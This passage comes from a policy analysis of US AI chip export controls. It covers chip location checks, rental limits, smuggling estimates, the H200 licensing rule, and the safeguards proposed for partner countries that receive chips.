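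That answers the objection about kill switches but only part of the one about security. Any new software that accepts messages from outside can have a flaw. The risk seems manageable if the software only signs a number and outside experts can inspect the code. The chips already have secret keys and receive updates from Nvidia, which give a customer who distrusts the company more reason to worry than location checks do.

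Privacy is a smaller concern for most customers. The landmark server needs the chip's identity and response time, but not the user's data or model. A complete record of responses could still be sensitive, because it would show how many chips a company has and when it switches them on.

For governments, this is a question of sovereignty. A defense ministry in the Gulf may not want an American company to know how much computing power it has, and G42 sells its services partly by promising to keep such things under local control. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. If buyers elsewhere came to share China's suspicion, American chipmakers could lose sales.

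Host governments could get some control in return by helping to run the building that houses a landmark server, which would send BIS only a yes or no for each site. But BIS would then have to trust the host not to tamper with the server, and some of the countries where it most wants checks are those it trusts least. Buyers may still accept the checks if they get chips faster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports, which is plausible for countries such as Malaysia, where BIS mainly fears onward shipment.

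### Pax Pass covers the journey

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg said the Pax Silica coalition would soon start Pax Pass, a platform for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama. The National reports that the platform would combine pre-approved processing, cargo verification and an AI assessment of risk to "reduce friction" in shipping.

Pax Pass might catch a crate whose contents do not match its documents, such as a server declared as a storage chassis. But the best-documented routes in Asia, from Malaysia to Shanghai and from India to Russia, are far from Panama.

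The scheme as announced also covers only goods in transit. It does not check whether a chip stays in the data center after delivery, who uses it or whether someone copies the model weights stored there. Its main purpose is to speed up trade, and pre-approval could help a smuggler who qualified as a trusted shipper. This is plausible, since Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner.

Pax Pass could become more useful if it recorded the serial number of every chip and shared the list with BIS. Inspectors would then know which chips to look for at the data center. Members would have to agree to share those records, which the Pax Silica Declaration does not require.

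### The right place and the wrong user

Even a perfect location system would have missed much of what worried US officials about Megaspeed, because it would not show who was using the chips. An operator in Johor could pass every check of signal delays and serial numbers while renting all its chips to a developer in Shenzhen.

One of the separate checks Avellar and Grunewald propose compares a customer's order with its line of business. It might have flagged the AI servers that the pharmaceutical company Shreya bought. They rate this check low because a smuggler can set up a company whose stated business is renting out servers.

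Another method is to audit how much computing power a cloud provider gives each customer. The auditor would use billing records and computer logs to estimate the total number of operations:

$$\text{operations} = \text{peak speed} \times \text{share of peak used} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{number of chips}$$

The paper predates the November 2026 rule on rented chips, and its formula does not quite fit that rule. BIS limits the computing power Chinese customers can use at one time to about 758 H100s per data center, but does not limit the operations they perform over a quarter. A customer that runs 1,500 H100s at 20 percent of their peak speed performs as many operations as one that runs 750 at 40 percent, but only the first is over the limit. Auditors would therefore have to record how many chips each customer had access to, as well as how much work the chips did.

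They would also have to identify the customer. A Chinese developer could rent through several companies or from several providers, so that each account looked modest. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. US law protects banks that share such information, and cloud providers in Malaysia or the UAE would probably want similar protection before telling competitors about their customers.

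## What wider access gains and what it costs

No set of checks would catch every leak, so a government that supplies chips to a new country accepts some leakage in exchange for what the country brings to the coalition. Americans disagree about whether the exchange is worth making. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips and that sales keep it dependent on American ones.

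Anthropic and the "tech hawks" take the other side. They think that AI may soon build its own successors, and that the United States should use its lead in computing power while it lasts. Anthropic also wants to slow its own development for safety, which is easier to justify if China slows down too. Both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them.

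The same dispute extends to third countries. Jacob Helberg of the State Department and Brad Smith of Microsoft favor wider access for partners, who might otherwise turn to China. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, from the left, argue for containment.

### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

Huawei had few chips to offer them in 2026. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s that year, compared with an American total of 6.89 million. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts Huawei's output at under 4 percent of Nvidia's. The group thinks the share could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory chips.

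Even IFP's upper estimate equals only about 550,000 H100s, and Chinese companies would buy them all. By the end of October 2026, sellers in China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report. Huawei therefore has little commercial reason to send many chips to Malaysia or Kazakhstan, though Beijing could still subsidize exports of a few thousand for political reasons.

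The argument for wider access may get stronger. ServerNews, a Russian technology site, reports that Huawei says its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, will be available in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. But China would probably have pursued its own chips regardless of US policy. When the United States began licensing H200 chip exports to China, Beijing restricted imports and told companies to favor Chinese processors.

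### Revenue, electricity and capital

Selling older chips abroad could help pay for newer ones. The Elcano Royal Institute describes this as a "moving gap", in which China buys chips that American companies have already replaced and the revenue funds the next generation. Sales to China contributed little to that funding in 2026. In the quarter that ended in October, licensed sales of H200s and related chips to China made up $2.4 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, about 2 percent. Nvidia's profit that quarter was $65.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

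Chinese customers who rent chips in third countries matter more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on rented chips could cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, or 10 to 14 percent of the current annual rate, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of the company's backlog of orders. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, turning away one buyer mostly changes who gets the chip. The argument that restrictions reduce Nvidia's revenue would be much stronger if demand for chips slumped.

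The case for partners' electricity is stronger. Data centers in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. At 1 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100, that is 700 to 900 megawatts. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would eventually use five gigawatts, about 9 percent of the 56 gigawatts of data centers that ChinaTalk expects in the United States by the end of 2026.

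However, the tenants at the Johor and Batam sites were probably Chinese, so most of this construction helped the companies that the controls were meant to restrain. The mix of tenants could change. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company whose major customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its clients by mid-2027, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in Mint. American developers may well want the space because they face local opposition and delays at home.

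It is harder to tell how much capital the partners have delivered. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three Pax Silica members have made funding commitments through their sovereign wealth funds, but that money has not necessarily been paid. At a steady pace, the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge would come to about $230 billion in its first 20 months. Official US statistics show only tens of billions in Emirati direct investment, although they appear with a delay. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warn that such pledges often include projects already under way, and advise against trading large numbers of chips for promises of this kind.

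### How long leverage lasts

Washington can refuse to send more chips but cannot easily disable those already abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy think the threat of refusal is still Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years.

A country that lost its supply would also fall behind before its chips wore out. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at the same rate, a country that had 5 percent of it and could buy no more chips would have 2 percent after one year and under 1 percent after two. It could still do a great deal of harm with the chips it had, since designing a weapon or running a stolen model doesn't require a fixed share of the world's computing power.

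Companies that want more American chips have responded to pressure. In early November 2026, Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. A day after the rule on rented chips took effect, the data-center company Damac gave up a deposit to get out of a $49 million land deal in Malaysia. But industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some smaller operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China.

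There is less evidence that sales give Washington leverage over China itself. Elcano's analysts doubt that Chinese developers would become dependent on Nvidia, because the developers design their systems to use several kinds of chip and can switch within months. But those developers are paying three times last year's price for H200s, which suggests that switching is harder than the analysts think.

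### What containment buys

Foreign chips supply a large part of China's computing power. IFP estimated in October 2026 that rented chips provided 24 percent of it and smuggled chips another 22 percent. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of the total, but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, because they tend to sit in larger clusters. These estimates are shaky; in April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third.

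ChinaTalk also estimated that every 10 percent of China's rented computing power that the November rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore cause a delay of roughly six months.

Export controls can delay China's access to computing power without delaying its models' capabilities as much. According to ServerNews' account of the IFP report, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. IFP attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Controls can still limit how many people and companies China can serve, because a distilled model needs chips to run.

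Rhodium modeled the ratio of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad. Its results for 2030 depend as much on Chinese factories as on American policy.

| American policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | If it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Let China rent through large American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
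| Enforce limits on renting and smuggling, end H200 licenses | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict chip controls preserve a larger lead whether or not China solves its production problems, but they gain much less if it does. Their value therefore depends partly on the controls on chipmaking tools and know-how.

### How many chips have reached China illegally

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about a tenth of the computing power China acquired that year for training models.

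The method was a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each unknown quantity, calculates a total and repeats the process many times to get a range. CNAS simulated two routes:

- Shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them.
- Smugglers set up working cloud companies, buy larger numbers from server makers and re-export some of them.

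The researchers based the number of front companies and the size of their orders on press reports where they could. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, whose stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same server twice, and CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than two H100-equivalents.

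Epoch blended two estimates. The first started from 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press reports, reduced that figure for allegations that might be false, and raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, added an allowance for buyers who smuggle their own, and came to 700,000.

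Two cases account for nearly 90 percent of the 282,000. The alleged Supermicro scheme accounts for 141,000. Another 111,000 comes from the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed, some of which Nvidia says it has since found. Epoch allowed for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips had reached China, but the result still depends heavily on a few investigations.

Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, each worth the $264,108 declared for each "storage chassis" sent to Shanghai, it would amount to about 12,000 servers, or 97,000 chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries often disagree about the origin of goods that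 pass through a port such as Hong Kong.

| Estimate | Period | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| IFP | 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents | Not given in press accounts |

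The last figure is IFP's 22 percent multiplied by the 4.6 million H100-equivalents it estimates China has access to. The other estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch borrowed part of its model. Still, many assumptions would have to be wrong for the total to be only a few thousand.

### An illustrative calculation

A government deciding whether to admit a country needs to know how much computing power the decision would add to what restricted users already have:

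$$\text{leaked computing} = (\text{chips admitted} \times \text{share diverted or rented}) - \text{what those users would have obtained anyway}$$

Suppose that a new member receives 500,000 H100s. The shares below are invented for illustration and do not describe any particular country.

| | 2% diverted | 20% rented |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that restricted users gain | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Leak if they would have obtained half as many elsewhere | 5,000 | 50,000 |
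| Leak if they would have obtained 90% as many elsewhere | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, renting leaks ten times as much as smuggling, although the rented chips never move. If renters had good alternatives and smugglers had none, each leak would be 10,000 chips.

The calculation leaves out time. A smuggled chip might run for four years, so 10,000 of them would provide 40,000 chip-years of computing. Renters with 100,000 chips would use that much in about five months, and an operator could then cut them off. But in just 90 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed could perform about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That is three times the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model, and the renters could keep whatever they had trained.

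The November 2026 rule should make a 20 percent rental share much less likely. If the 500,000 chips were in 25 unconnected data centers of 20,000 each, restricted users could rent about 757 chips per site before the operator's suppliers needed a license. That is roughly 19,000 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total, though BIS could still license more.

### How the H200 rule changes the baseline

What restricted users "would have obtained anyway" depends partly on which chips the US government lets companies sell them directly. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth.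 The H200 is well under both limits, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at about 20,900 TPP.

The rule also limits the total TPP of each product sent to China and Macau to half of what its maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to one million to China and Macau. Each product has its own cap, so the rule doesn't limit the total across products.

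An exporter must meet several other conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The buyer and anyone using the chips remotely must not be a military or blacklisted user, and the buyer must have procedures for checking.
- The exporter must name any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment.

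Testing confirms a chip's performance but not where it ends up. It also brings the chips into the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

One condition bars a buyer that rents out the chips from giving model weights trained on them to any user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this might stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from publishing a model it had trained on H200s. BIS would have trouble proving which chips a developer had used.

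BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports and for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Johor, even though American inspectors could visit Johor more easily. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned every application without acting on it.

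By the end of May 2026, BIS had approved sales to China of 879,000 of the 3.4 million H200s and AMD equivalents that companies had requested, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. Tencent received permission for 150,000. The approved chips have more total computing power than all the chips smuggled through 2025, based on Epoch's median estimate.

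Far fewer of these chips have gone into use. Reuters' sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each and that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to bring them in. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At around $30,000 each, that many chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, enough for only about 80,000. Nvidia may have recorded the rest earlier, or the sources may have overestimated the number. On November 17, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China but did not explain why.

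The baseline depends on Beijing as well as Washington. If China released the chips in Hong Kong, a smuggled H100 would add much less to what Chinese developers could do, and smugglers would earn less from it. While Beijing holds those chips back, most of a leaked H100's computing power is a real gain. A leaked Blackwell is a real gain either way, because Washington still bars Blackwell sales and servers containing the chips cost over 20 million yuan ($3 million) in China.

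### Conditions for admitting a country

Several analysts would supply chips to more countries if those countries accept safeguards. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy offer the fullest list of safeguards, which they wrote for the Gulf deals of May 2025. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* focuses on how chips get from seller to buyer.

| Condition | Proposed by | What it would limit | Main weakness |
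|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on chip numbers | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | The size of any leak | Goes out of date quickly |
| Local export laws that restrict sales to China | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Onward shipment | Depends on local enforcement |
| Data centers run by, or jointly with, American companies | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Diversion by the operator | The operator can still rent to China |
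| Notice to BIS of each sale or transfer, and location checks | CNAS | Undetected diversion | Does not identify remote users |
| Certified distributors, approved shippers and digital waybills | CSIS | Diversion on the way | Does not cover what happens after delivery |
| Power to stop future supply | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | Repeated leaks | Does not recover chips |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on track to build frontier-scale data centers. Kazakhstan's plan for Ekibastuz, which calls for up to 250,000, falls between those amounts. But going by Epoch's growth rate, new computing capacity has roughly quadrupled since they wrote, so a sensible limit would now be higher.

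A quota would work better in stages. Suppose BIS released the 500,000 chips in five batches of 100,000 and inspected each batch before sending the next. If a smuggler took 2 percent of the first batch and inspectors noticed, the loss would be 2,000 chips instead of 10,000. Staging also gives the host government a reason to keep cooperating. However, it makes a large data center harder to plan, and investors would want to know in advance what counts as passing an inspection.

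Matched export laws matter more in some countries than in others. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would prioritize them for India and Southeast Asia, where smuggling is the main worry, and Shreya's exports to Russia support that choice. For the Gulf states, they would put more weight on stopping government funds from investing in Chinese AI and chip companies, which even a good export law would not prevent.

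Having an American company run a site is only a partial safeguard. An American company has more to lose from smuggling and is easier to prosecute, but it may still rent chips to Chinese companies when the law allows, as Oracle reportedly agreed to do with 100,000 chips for Tencent. A contract for an American-run site should therefore restrict who the site's customers can be, as well as name its operator.

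The power to suspend supply makes the other conditions enforceable. It works best with staged deliveries, because a buyer still waiting for 400,000 chips has more to lose than one that already has them all. Washington would also have to be willing to use that power. Suspending supply to a country that provides uranium, hosts American troops or has invested in American AI companies would hurt the United States too, so it would help to write the grounds for suspension into the agreement before the first chips arrive.
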